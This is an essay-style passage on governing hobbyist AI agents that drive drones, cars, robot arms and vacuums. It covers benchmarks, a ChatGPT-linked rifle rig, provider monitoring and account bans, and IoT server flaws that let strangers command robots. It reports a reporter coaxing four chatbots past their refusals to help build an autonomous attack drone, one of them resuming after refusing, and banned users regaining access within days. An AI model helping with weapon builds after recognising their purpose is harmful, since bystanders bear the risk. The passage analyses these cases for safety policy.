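# Safety governance for hobbyist AI agents that control physical hardware

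## AI agents that private people connect to machines, and what they can do

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal set by a person. Most agents act only on files, websites and other software. A hobby agent is an AI agent that a private person runs for recreation on hardware that can move or act on its surroundings. It might fly a toy drone round a living room, paint with a cheap robot arm or steer a car.

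Hobbyist agents that control hardware belong to a wider field that researchers call physical AI. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines it as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. The definition also covers factory robots and commercial driverless cars, but those have a company responsible for them that regulators and courts can find. With a hobby agent, one person often buys the hardware, installs or writes the software, picks the model and stands beside the machine when it starts. The problem for safety governance is to find someone other than that person who can set effective limits.

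### One command, four layers

A command to a hobby agent passes through a model, an agent framework, a device controller and an actuator. *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, 2026) describes a December 2026 project that used all four. The project connected Anthropic's model Claude to a Ryze Tello, a small quadcopter with a forward camera, a downward height sensor and no means of sensing obstacles. Claude had to take off, find a certain picture on the wall of a room and hover with it centred in the camera's view.

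The drone sends video to a laptop, where one program keeps the newest frame and a small second model estimates the distance to everything in it. Claude receives the frame and takes about 5.6 seconds to choose a move. It can only request that move from the agent framework, the software that connects a model to tools, files and devices (Gorpynich calls his a harness). The framework's collision guard blocks any move that would end less than 0.35 metres from anything that has appeared on camera.

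If the guard allows the move, it goes to the device controller, the software and electronics nearest the machine. Here, the controller consists of a short Python program and the drone's flight electronics. The program sends a line of text such as "forward 50" over Wi-Fi, and the electronics turn it into motor speeds. The program never sends a move twice, because a repeated "forward" would carry the drone twice as far. The motors are the actuators, the parts that turn a signal into movement. A full round takes about nine seconds.

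The same chain can drive a car. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler gave four general-purpose models control of a real Toyota Corolla on a course of cones. According to 钛媒体's *不用专门训练自动驾驶，GPT-6 Astra已经能开真车了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, each model had three tools, which let it look around, set a direction and speed, and stop. Its commands went to openpilot, free driver-assistance software that car owners install themselves, which passed them to the steering, accelerator and brakes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, covering 134.7 metres in 5 minutes 22 seconds for $7.74 of model use. Claude Fable 5.1 came second, completing 45% of the course.

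| Layer | The $100 drone | The Corolla | Who could impose a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude | GPT-6 Astra and three others | The provider; for a downloaded model, its maker, and only before release |
| Agent framework | Home-made harness with a collision guard | A program offering three tools | The framework's authors; the owner |
| Device controller | Python program and flight electronics | openpilot on an add-on device | The manufacturer or the software's maintainers; a regulator, through them |
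| Actuator | Four small motors | Steering, accelerator, brakes | The manufacturer; a regulator, through limits on weight or power |

An owner can remove some of these rules far more easily than others. The framework is the weakest place to put a rule that must bind an unwilling owner. Gorpynich wrote his own collision guard and could delete it in a minute. Hobbyists who do not write their own framework can use an existing one, such as OpenClaw. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes it as free, open-source software that gives an existing model "hands" and lets the owner choose the model. Its developers can ship cautious defaults, but anyone may publish a modified copy, called a fork, without them.

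Firmware inside a sealed drone is hard to change, and a small motor is harder still, since no prompt or software edit will make it strong. But a rule at the actuator applies whatever the drone is used for, so a weight limit restricts a drone looking for a lost child as much as one following an ex-partner.

The people behind the Corolla test also relied on precautions they chose themselves, outside the four layers. They used an empty car park, limited the car to 12.6 km/h in software, and had an engineer in the driver's seat ready to brake (Хамадеев, 2026, *Токенский дрифт*).

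### Models from a provider and models from a download

The safety measures available at the top layer depend on where the model runs. A provider is a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells or gives access to it. Every picture from the drone and every chosen move passes through those servers, so the provider can keep records, refuse a request or close the account. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run, and its maker cannot withdraw it. Before release, the maker can train the model to refuse certain requests, but anyone with a copy can later retrain it without telling anyone.

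Hobbyists have ordinary reasons to prefer a downloaded model. Raspberry Pi, which makes cheap single-board computers popular with hobbyists, published a guide to running OpenClaw on its boards. The guide's main example, a wedding photo booth, uses an OpenAI model through a paid API key. The guide then explains how to connect a model running on the owner's own hardware instead, and lists privacy, shorter delays and no fees as advantages. A person who follows that advice is also no longer under the provider's oversight, and probably hasn't thought about that.

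The best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones (those available only through a provider), but they tend to catch up within months. In *Open-weight models*, a tracker kept by the research institute Epoch AI, the institute found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on a general index of ability, which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The tracker also lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills in October 2026, and one of about seven months in September on a spatial reasoning test that asks models about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

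*How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks and gives a wider range, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure is probably fairer, because developers can tune a model towards questions they have seen.

For machines that move, spatial reasoning is the closest of these proxies. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If the seven-month lag holds, a model of similar spatial ability will be free to download around April 2027. It may be too large to run at home, because the largest open-weight models need more memory than a household computer has. That may not be true for long either. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best performance within a year or less.

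*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, published in September 2026, found that small open models navigate a drone well but are bad at keeping to the required command format and at ending the task. Failing to end a task is a serious fault in a flying machine. Still, a safety rule that works only through providers delays access to any given ability by roughly four to ten months, and somewhat longer for people with modest computers.

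### What the agents can already do

Until recently, the difficulty of hobby robotics was an unofficial safeguard. Two experiments by Anthropic show how much easier the hobby has become.

In August 2025 Anthropic randomly split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had one day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's handset, then with its own program, and finally without human steering. *Project Fetch* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

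Most of the aided team's advantage came from connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The unaided team discarded the easiest method because of false claims online, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Once connected, that team wrote its control program faster than its rivals did. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball without human steering.

Before that day, the organisers had tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, the current model at the time, could do the work alone, but it got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the attempt in *Project Fetch*, using Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved commands and let the model move from task to task. Over three trials, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The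 team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it had taken 361 minutes.

The comparison is limited because it involved only two teams, and the unaided one consisted of people who use Claude every day and had just lost access to it. A working roboticist would presumably have beaten both teams, but the typical hobbyist is not a roboticist, so beginners are the right comparison here. Opus 4.7's failure to complete the fetch is a more telling limit. It walked the robot around behind the ball but could not nudge the ball back, which takes fast correction after each touch. A researcher with more robotics experience did manage to program the fetch.

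The 2025 experiment also produced a near miss. The team with Claude commanded its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot walked towards them until the organiser grabbed it and switched it off. Nobody was hurt, because the organiser was within arm's reach and the robot was slow and light enough to catch. Anthropic attributes the incident to human arithmetic, which is fair, since the command was valid and the robot executed it correctly. A guard like Gorpynich's, which checks distance before each move, would have had a good chance of blocking the command.

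Drones are harder to catch. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* set models the task of flying a drone through an office to find a particular person and follow them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, turned the task into a benchmark, Drone-Bench, with five sub-tasks:

- Reconstruct: build a 3D model of the office from video and slice it into a flat map of obstacles.
- Localize: work out from the camera's view where the drone is on that map.
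- Navigate: plan a route between rooms and fly it, correcting for drift.
- Detect: pick out the target in the video from a photograph of their face.
- Follow: keep the target in view at a steady distance.

Andon Labs set the bar for each sub-task at the result its own staff had reached with the help of coding agents. The company ran 15 models from three developers in simulation. The best, Claude Fable 5, passed the bar on four of the five sub-tasks in its best run out of ten, and on three on average. On Reconstruct, it reached only about 47% of the bar. On the real drone, it detected and followed a person better than the reference program did, but it also flew into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

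The averages in these tests trail the best runs by about six months. The average matters more for safety than the single good run needed for a demonstration video, because people in the room are exposed to every run. Even the averages come from easy conditions, with one floor plan, a few people, slow flight and no outdoor crowds.

Drone-Bench also did not include the models released in the autumn of 2026, which improved most visibly in spatial reasoning, the weakness behind the wall collision. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes GPT-6 Astra giving a robot arm exact positions for its gripper, whereas earlier general models gave only broad instructions for other software to carry out. An OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap arm, and the fifth attempt was strikingly good. Astra still pauses for seconds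 at a time to reason, and it is far too large to run on board a robot. Some researchers Williams interviewed doubt that such a model will ever react fast enough to sudden changes.

Models can get around this slowness by writing a program that runs the machine at full speed, as they did in Drone-Bench and Project Fetch. Once the program exists, the hobbyist no longer needs the model, so the provider cannot stop the drone by closing the account.

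### Why the hardware matters more than the model

The harm a moving machine can do depends heavily on its kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

The same model, with the same rate of mistakes, could steer a small drone or a car. A 250-gram drone at 15 metres per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 0.25 × 15², or about 28 joules. A 1,700-kilogram car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) has ½ × 1,700 × 30², or 765,000 joules, about 27,000 times as much.

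Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a speed limit is an unusually effective safeguard. At the 12.6 km/h that the DrivingBench team allowed, a 1,700-kilogram car carries about 10,400 joules, roughly a seventieth of its energy at motorway speed. That is still some 370 times the drone's energy, which is a reason to keep the engineer in the driver's seat as well.

A machine's speed also determines whether a slow AI model can control it at all. Gorpynich's drone can hover during the 5.6 seconds Claude takes to make a decision, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 168 metres in that time. Astra's successful run averaged about 1.5 km/h, which is slower than walking pace.

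Energy is a rough guide and misses some hazards. Williams lists an Astra demonstration of slicing cucumbers, where the arm needs very little energy to hurt someone because the blade is sharp. Heaters, door locks and anything that can start a fire also need their own limits.

### Accident, intrusion and misuse

People worry about three different things when they worry about hobby agents, and a rule that deals with one may be useless against another.

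An accident is harm that the machine causes and its owner did not intend. The runaway robot and the flight into the wall are both examples. An owner who means no harm will keep a speed cap switched on, stay out of crowds and read a checklist if someone has written a good one. It matters little that such owners could remove the cap, because they don't want to.

In an intrusion, an outsider takes over a machine whose owner is innocent and often unaware. Agent frameworks make this worse because they must read files, hold passwords and run commands to be useful. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, cited by Scientific American, described this trade-off as "punching holes through every boundary we spent decades building". Raspberry Pi recommends keeping OpenClaw on a separate board, away from the owner's main computer, but a reader pointed out in a comment on the guide that the board is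 still on the home network. Operating a machine carefully and with good intentions does not prevent intrusion, so the useful rules concern passwords, updates and what a device accepts from strangers. These rules fall mainly on manufacturers and framework developers because few owners can inspect the code.

In deliberate misuse, the owner is the threat. The Drone-Bench task could help a rescue team, but it also describes stalking, and OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* described it that way. Someone who wants to stalk a person will delete the collision guard if it gets in the way, ignore a club's safety code, and switch to an open-weight model if a provider refuses. That leaves measures that do not depend on the owner's consent, such as limits in the hardware on sale, ways for others to identify a machine and its operator, and criminal penalties afterwards.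 These measures also affect every harmless hobbyist, though most would have kept the guard on anyway.

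## The voice-controlled rifle and the limits of closing an account

A video circulating by early January 2025 showed a man standing beside a rifle on a motorized rig about the size of a washing machine. He told ChatGPT that they were under attack from the front left and front right, and asked it to respond. The rig turned and fired to both sides almost immediately, and a cheerful voice offered further help. Its builder, an engineer who goes by the name STS 3D, had connected the rig to OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets developers' programs hold spoken conversations with its models.

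OpenAI ended the developer's access. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, Tangermann reports that the company said it had "proactively identified this violation of our policies" and told the developer to stop before the reporter got in touch. Slashdot, a technology news forum, carried the story under the same headline on 9 January 2025.

OpenAI's spokesperson cited two rules in its usage policies. One bars customers from building or using weapons with its products, which plainly covers a rifle. The other says they may not "automate certain systems that can affect personal safety". This rule could cover much ordinary hobby robotics, including a car, and the word "certain" leaves OpenAI to decide how much.

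The video shows less than the headlines suggest. Futurism, which reported on the rifle before the cut-off, said it appeared to be firing blanks. The man gave the directions, and the model turned his spoken sentence into commands for the rig. The model did not have to find a target or tell an intruder from a neighbour in the scene.

"Proactively" is also a weak word here, because it only means before a journalist asked, and by then the video was already popular. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reports that OpenAI had viewed the video, but the statement it quotes doesn't mention one. OpenAI could have learned of the rifle from the video or from its own traffic. If it was the video, OpenAI caught STS 3D because he publicized the rifle, which someone planning a shooting would not do. If OpenAI noticed the rifle in its traffic, it might also catch people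 who keep quiet.

### What a provider can do, and what it needs

A provider can write a usage policy, monitor traffic, close accounts and have its models refuse requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has the fullest published evidence on how well these measures work. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of those involved were state-linked groups, contractors or criminals. They worked harder to avoid detection than a hobbyist would, so their successes probably overstate what a hobbyist could get away with. On the other hand, the company can only describe the people it caught.

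A usage policy depends on customers knowing and caring about it. Many do, and the policy gives the provider grounds to act against the rest. The policy is also a business decision that the provider can change. Tangermann notes that OpenAI had quietly removed language against military use from its policies in the previous year, and that in December 2024 it announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril. OpenAI did not give the same latitude to STS 3D, a private individual with no apparent military ties.

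Monitoring depends on having requests to review, but some services promise business customers that they will keep no record of them. One reseller in Anthropic's report used such an arrangement to hide what its users were asking. Misuse is also often hard to recognise in hobby robotics, because code that turns a motor towards a sound looks much the same whether the motor carries a camera or a gun. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russia-based team that was designing a swarm of attack drones, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work.

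To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise its purpose from what the user reveals. In one case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying software, but did less well when the same person asked for small pieces of work that looked harmless. It also refused many, but not all, requests from a group in Yemen that was writing guidance software for rockets. Anthropic has since added classifiers, which are separate programs that screen traffic for weapons work. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) says these classifiers will be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian uses.

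Closing an account works only if the person still needs it and cannot get another. The operator of one reseller platform regained access within days of a ban. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the account ended Claude's help with the design but did not stop the surveillance.

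The rifle case has the same weakness on a much smaller scale. OpenAI could take away the voice and the speech interpretation, but STS 3D kept the rifle, the motors and whatever software did the aiming.

Providers can make it harder for a banned user to move to another company by sharing what they find. For example, Anthropic uncovered a network of fake political commentary in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. A similar warning about a hobbyist would raise privacy questions, since most people whose robot projects look alarming will have done nothing wrong.

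### Two drone trials in 2026

NBC News reported on an evaluation in which a drone costing about $100 followed a person around a house by recognising their face. According to the account carried by OODA Loop, programs built with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies directed the drone through doorways and around lamps. The flight was "(mostly) human-free", and how much people helped may matter a lot. In the similar Drone-Bench test by Anthropic and Andon Labs, the best model could not get a real drone from one room to another by itself.

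The models wrote the programs, so a provider's best chance to intervene came while they were writing them. At that stage, a request to follow a consenting colleague can be identical to a request to follow an ex-partner. Refusing both would also stop people who want a drone to film them cycling.

The other trial was a deliberate attempt to get past the safeguards. *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how Matt Smith, a freelance reporter with no engineering background, spent months trying to build an autonomous attack drone with advice from four popular chatbots. All four helped him after some hesitation. One later refused outright when the purpose became obvious, but after about an hour it resumed helping, with restrictions that Smith ignored.

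He did not end up with a working weapon. In a test in late July, the drone correctly flew a planned route by itself and returned to within a few feet of its starting point, but it got its height wrong and crashed into the ground.

Smith wanted to show that anyone could build such a weapon, so his report that he failed is easy to believe. The providers' refusals contributed little to that failure. They delayed him by hours, and he programmed a computer to recognise and track a moving target in one day. Wiring, missing parts and crashes delayed him by months, even after he had hired people who understood drones.

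Smith was a beginner, so this failure is weak evidence of what an experienced builder could do. A hobbyist who already builds drones would have avoided most of Smith's trouble. The obstacle that stopped Smith, connecting software to a machine, is also becoming easier to overcome. The same difficulty arose in the robot-dog experiments described earlier, and a newer model then got through it in minutes.

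### Was the language model the dangerous part?

Many people who saw the rifle video pointed out that ChatGPT was the least dangerous thing in it. The rifle could injure someone without a chatbot, and a fixed list of voice commands could have replaced the conversation. Live Science's *AI drone that could hunt and kill people built in just hours* describes an earlier case that supports this point, in which two engineers made a small drone fly at people at full speed. They used an object-detection model, a much narrower kind of AI than ChatGPT that identifies things in a picture, and added facial recognition that worked at up to 10 metres. One of them said the build took a few hours.

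That is a good objection to treating the closed account as a solution, because OpenAI removed the part of the rifle that was easiest to replace. It is a weaker objection to having the rule. Any model that fires a gun on spoken commands can mishear them, and a model that is free to interpret "respond accordingly" can fail in more ways than a switch. That danger exists even if the owner means no harm and has loaded live ammunition by mistake.

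Language models have also taken on more of the work since January 2025. The rifle's model interpreted speech, while the models in the NBC report and Smith's project wrote software that found and followed a target, which is much closer to the dangerous part. A provider that watches only for people connecting its model to a gun will miss someone who asks it for a program and then disconnects.

### No account to close

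Gizmodo pointed out at the time that plenty of open-source models could do the same job, and that no provider could have cut those off. In its September 2026 tests, Anthropic found that the open-weight models were worse than the best closed ones at weapons-related engineering, but still capable enough to be a concern. Anthropic warned against assuming that this gap makes the open-weight models safe.

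A provider has no way to stop a determined person from taking that route. 

But few hobbyists are that determined, and provider rules still apply to the many who choose hosted models because they are stronger or easier to set up. STS 3D used a hosted model although alternatives existed, and Smith used four. Even people with strong reasons to leave hosted models often stay. The reseller returned within days of a ban, which shows how easy bans are to evade, but also how much its customers valued a hosted model.

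The rules therefore work best on people who are willing to listen. A refusal or warning may be a careless builder's first sign that a project is dangerous, and it comes before anyone is hurt. It also delays deliberate misuse somewhat and perhaps leaves a record for investigators.

### What the law already forbids

Criminal penalties can be much more severe than losing an account for breaking a usage policy, and they apply whichever model a person uses. The Bulletin notes that the United States has no regulatory scheme aimed at keeping language models from such uses, so the relevant laws are mostly about weapons, aircraft and stalking.

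US federal law has no specific rule for a rifle on a motorized mount, but it bans private possession of machine guns made after May 1986. It defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". In 2003 a federal appeals court applied that definition to a rifle with a motor that worked the trigger repeatedly. A rig that fires a burst on one spoken command could meet the definition under the same reading, depending on how it works.

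Most states banned shooting animals over the internet with a remote-controlled rifle after a Texas website offered it to customers in 2005. Those laws protect game animals, so they would not cover a voice-controlled rifle pointed at a wall.

The law on armed drones is clearer. Since 2018, federal law has prohibited operating a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, with a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. Wisconsin makes it a felony to operate a weaponized drone, and Nevada makes it a felony to arm one.

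These drone laws do not cover a gun on a robot dog or a fixed turret. A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2023 would have banned the manufacture, sale and use of armed robots in general, with exceptions for the military and some others. Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, supported it, but the legislature did not pass it in that session.

Following someone with a drone can be illegal even if the drone is unarmed. Stalking statutes generally cover repeated conduct that frightens or seriously distresses a person, whatever tool the stalker uses, and North Dakota extended its harassment and stalking laws to robots in 2025. Illinois's biometric privacy law also requires private parties, including individuals, to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and it lets people sue over violations. Enforcing any of these laws depends on the victim or the police identifying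 the operator, which is hard when the drone is small and on the far side of a fence.

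## The vacuum-cleaner owner who reached 7,000 machines

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new robot vacuum with a PlayStation 5 controller because it sounded fun. The vacuum was a Romo, made by the drone company DJI, which owners are meant to control with DJI's phone app. Early in 2026, Azdoufal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to work out how that app communicated with DJI's servers, and then built his own app. When he connected it, about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded as if he owned them.

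The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* first reported the story in February. Its reporter, Sean Hollister, wondered whether the AI tool had made the robots up, so he gave Azdoufal the serial number of a Romo that a colleague was reviewing in another country. Azdoufal correctly reported that the robot was cleaning the living room on 80% battery, and within minutes he had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home. His laptop listed 6,700 devices in nine minutes. He could reach more than 10,000 when counting DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers.

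AI helped with the software, which made the project feasible for someone who says he isn't a security professional, but no AI agent drove the vacuum. A hobby agent that sent its commands through the same servers would have had access to the same machines, and if its model had picked the wrong serial number, it could have moved a stranger's vacuum.

### A login without an ownership check

A server that controls household machines needs to check who is connecting (authentication) and which machines that person may see and command (authorization). DJI's servers confirmed that Azdoufal was a real customer but did not check which vacuum was his, so he could also access other customers' machines.

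DJI replied that it had always encrypted the traffic between the vacuums and its servers. Encryption offered little protection here because it keeps outsiders from reading the traffic, and Azdoufal was a logged-in customer.

Azdoufal said he could steer other people's vacuums, watch and listen through them, map their homes and find their rough location. Hollister could check only some of this, because DJI had blocked driving and camera access to other people's machines before the demonstration. He saw only floor plans and status messages from those machines. The only live video he saw was of Azdoufal's own living room, a feed Azdoufal opened without the security PIN. Azdoufal says he had tested the wider access earlier with a friend, and DJI conceded a "theoretical potential" for strangers to see live video.

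### Report, denial and repair

DJI says it found the fault itself in late January, released a first patch on 8 February and completed a second on 10 February. The second was needed because the first had not reached every server. Yet on 10 February a DJI spokesperson told The Verge that the company had resolved the issue the week before. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed Hollister thousands of machines reporting in. By the next morning Azdoufal could no longer reach any of them, including his own.

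Azdoufal doubts that DJI found the fault first. He says the company ignored his emails and sent only robotic replies on X, where he was posting his discoveries as he made them. The patch of 8 February shows that DJI knew about the fault before the demonstration, but not how the company found out. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) praises him for going to the company and waiting, which seems inconsistent with his own account. He told The Verge that he didn't follow the rules, and that following them would probably have kept the breach open much longer.

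DJI's description of the harm also changed. In February it attributed nearly all the suspicious activity to researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". Those exceptions are few among 7,000 machines, but each could be a stranger looking into a home. DJI's early March statement, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, leaves them out and reports no evidence that anyone misused customers' data.

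The same statement said that updates had fully resolved the issue. But Azdoufal had found other flaws. Hollister reported in *DJI will pay $30K to the man who accidentally hacked 7,000 Romo* (2026) that DJI expected to need up to another month to fix the worst of them. It had fixed the PIN flaw by late February. DJI also agreed to pay Azdoufal $30,000 for one discovery, without saying which.

### The same mistake in a machine with blades

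In May 2026 Andreas Makris, a security researcher working from Germany, showed that a far more dangerous machine had much the same weakness. Yarbo's $5,000 yard robot weighs about 90 kilograms, runs on tracks and takes a mower, snowblower or other attachment. Makris was tracking more than 11,000 of them. *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) describes how he retrieved owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact coordinates. Hollister drove to two of the locations and found the owners, who recognised their passwords.

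Makris also said that he could release the emergency stop remotely. If so, an owner who pressed it before clearing the blades was relying on a software setting that someone else could change.

With one owner's permission, Hollister lay down in the mower's path while Makris drove it from nearly 6,000 miles away. The blades were off, and the mower ran in reverse so that its tracks would reach him first. It climbed onto his chest and pinned him until Makris backed it away. Hollister was the only person at the house, so nobody else could have pressed the stop button. By contrast, the team that let AI models drive a Corolla kept an engineer ready to brake.

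Yarbo had first assured Makris that his machine "remains completely secure and under your exclusive control". Makris could not find a security contact at the company and published his findings on 7 May without waiting for a fix. The next day Yarbo (2026) confirmed the main findings and apologised. Co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann wrote that the company had temporarily disabled its remote diagnostic access and reset the master passwords its machines had shared.

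The company still planned to keep remote access for its own staff, which Hollister criticised in *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower* (2026). Three days later Kohlmann told Hollister that only owners who asked for remote access would have it. By 10 June Yarbo reported that users could command only machines they owned or had permission to use, a check that had been missing. Makris had not been able to test the first repairs when Hollister asked him on 8 May.

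Other makers have had similar security flaws. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) describes a flaw in Shark vacuums that also let one machine's credentials work on others. A researcher had reported it in March, and it was still unfixed in July. In September, *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* (Olivier, 2026) reported 14 flaws, some allowing remote control, in the online services of Mammotion, another mower maker.

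### What the manufacturer owes

These are cases of intrusion, though Azdoufal's was accidental. Any mistake in his app should have affected only one vacuum, but DJI's design let it affect 7,000.

Only the manufacturer can add an ownership check, because owners cannot see or change the manufacturer's servers. Matt Petach, a retired network architect whose mower pinned Hollister, had put it on an isolated guest network, which is more than most owners would do. That may have protected his other devices, but it did not stop Makris from driving the mower.

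A machine that can injure someone also needs a stop control that works without the network. The control should cut power to the motors, and no outside message should be able to restore it. European machinery law already requires that releasing an emergency stop must not by itself restart a machine. Owners also benefit if a machine can work without the internet. *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that DJI introduced such a mode for the Romo 2 in October.

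The third duty is to give people somewhere to report faults and to answer their reports. Makris could not find such a channel at Yarbo. DJI had run a reward programme for nearly a decade, yet Azdoufal says nobody answered his emails, so having a reporting address is little evidence that a company responds to reports.

Some of this is already law. Since April 2024, Britain has banned shared default passwords on most connected consumer products and required their makers to publish a contact for reporting faults. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020, though only government lawyers can enforce the rule. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, covered in a later section, goes further.

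The British rules would catch a shared password or a missing contact more easily than a fault like the Romo's. The Romo had this fault despite holding three security certifications, including one to ETSI EN 303 645, the European baseline standard for connected consumer devices. It may have passed because that standard deals mainly with the device, while the error was on DJI's servers. A useful test would be to log in as one customer and try to command another customer's machine.

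### What regulators did

The Verge's reports on the two cases mention no fine, recall or formal investigation. Azerbaijan's government computer-emergency team posted a notice about the Romo, *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, but it imposed no penalties or requirements. The OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* is an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, with a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's views.

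US regulators have a precedent in the Federal Trade Commission's 2013 settlement with TRENDnet, a camera maker that had advertised its products as secure before strangers posted live video from nearly 700 of them online. Yarbo's assurance of "exclusive control" looks open to the same complaint, but the company made it in an email to one researcher, and the commission would probably want a claim made to customers.

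South Korean agencies took a more promising approach in 2025 by testing robot vacuums themselves. According to The Verge, the agencies found that hackers could view the camera feed of a Dreame model and steal photos from an Ecovacs and a Narwal, while Samsung and LG models did well. Such testing finds faults before a hobbyist stumbles on them and gives buyers a reason to prefer careful manufacturers.

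### What the tinkerer owes, and what the law protects

A person who only wants to control a vacuum can't be expected to audit DJI's servers. Once someone else's machine responds, though, the tinkerer should stop sending commands, collect only as much of other people's data as is needed to describe the fault, and tell the manufacturer. Any further test should use a machine whose owner has agreed, and someone should be beside the machine if it can hurt people.

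Azdoufal met some of these standards. He says he did not expose anyone's private data, and he gave an acquaintance only a limited version of his app. Listing 6,700 strangers' devices for a reporter is harder to defend, because the colleague's vacuum alone would have disproved DJI's claim that it had fixed the fault. Makris took a greater risk. Before the test at Petach's house, he steered a mower in upstate New York while it was cutting a field, and a camera on the machine is a poor way to check that no child is behind it. Hollister's report doesn't mention any permission from the mower's owner.

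The law gives the most protection to people who work only on their own machines. The EU's Software Directive lets a lawful user study a program, and decompile it where that is indispensable for making another program work with it. A seller's terms cannot remove these rights. In the United States, a copyright exemption renewed in 2024 lets people bypass software locks on lawfully acquired devices for good-faith security research. Azdoufal's original plan, an app for his own vacuum, was close to what these rules protect.

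Computer-crime law becomes the larger worry once a tinkerer reaches a stranger's machine. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that users exceed their authorization when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but it left open whether written rules can set those limits or only technical barriers can. Azdoufal's defence, that he bypassed nothing, would matter a great deal if only technical barriers count. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing.

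Azdoufal lives in Spain, where the offence of unlawful access requires a breach of security measures, so the same defence might work there. But it can fail, as it did in Germany in January 2024, when a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for entering a company's database with a password the company had left readable in its own software. Although he had reported the flaw, a higher court upheld the fine. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who find such flaws if they mean no harm, go no further than necessary, report promptly to the authorities and do not publish without consent.

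Companies also set their own terms for security research. DJI tells researchers to use only their own accounts and never to touch real customers' data. It allows itself 90 business days, more than four months, to fix all but the least serious flaws, and even after that it prohibits publication without its written permission. DroneXL reports that in 2017 DJI offered the researcher Kevin Finisterre $30,000, then made a thinly veiled threat under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act during a dispute over a secrecy agreement, and that he turned down the money.

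Both cases count against rules that require people who find security flaws to stay silent. DJI's account of its repair remained wrong until a reporter watched thousands of vacuums appear, and Yarbo admitted its problem one day after publication. But publishing early also alerts attackers to a flaw in a machine with blades before its owners can update it. A fixed deadline, after which the finder may publish without the company's consent, would work better than giving the company a permanent veto or requiring no delay.

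Security fixes can also lock out hobbyists. Hollister (2026), in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*, notes that Yarbo will give each machine its own master password but keep it from the owner, which makes the company's promises harder to check. Security requires that one owner's password not open another's mower, but this is possible without locking owners out of their own. A documented local connection, limited to the machine in the room, would have let Azdoufal use his gamepad without connecting to DJI's servers.

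## OpenClaw on home robots and limits set outside the model

When a hobbyist builds a robot from parts and runs a downloaded model on it, there is no manufacturer to repair the robot's servers and no model provider to close the account. Safety then depends on whatever controls exist between the model and the motors. In some projects, the only control is a text file with an instruction for the model to be careful.

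*Getting out of the way* (Bercik, 2026) describes how AI agents set up and ran a robot arm for a man with 25 years in software and no robotics experience. He bought a ready-assembled SO-101 arm for $415, added a $50 webcam and found an eight-year-old Raspberry Pi in a drawer. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running Astra, installed the control software. Much of its early work was on code to cut power to the arm's motors if it detected an overload.

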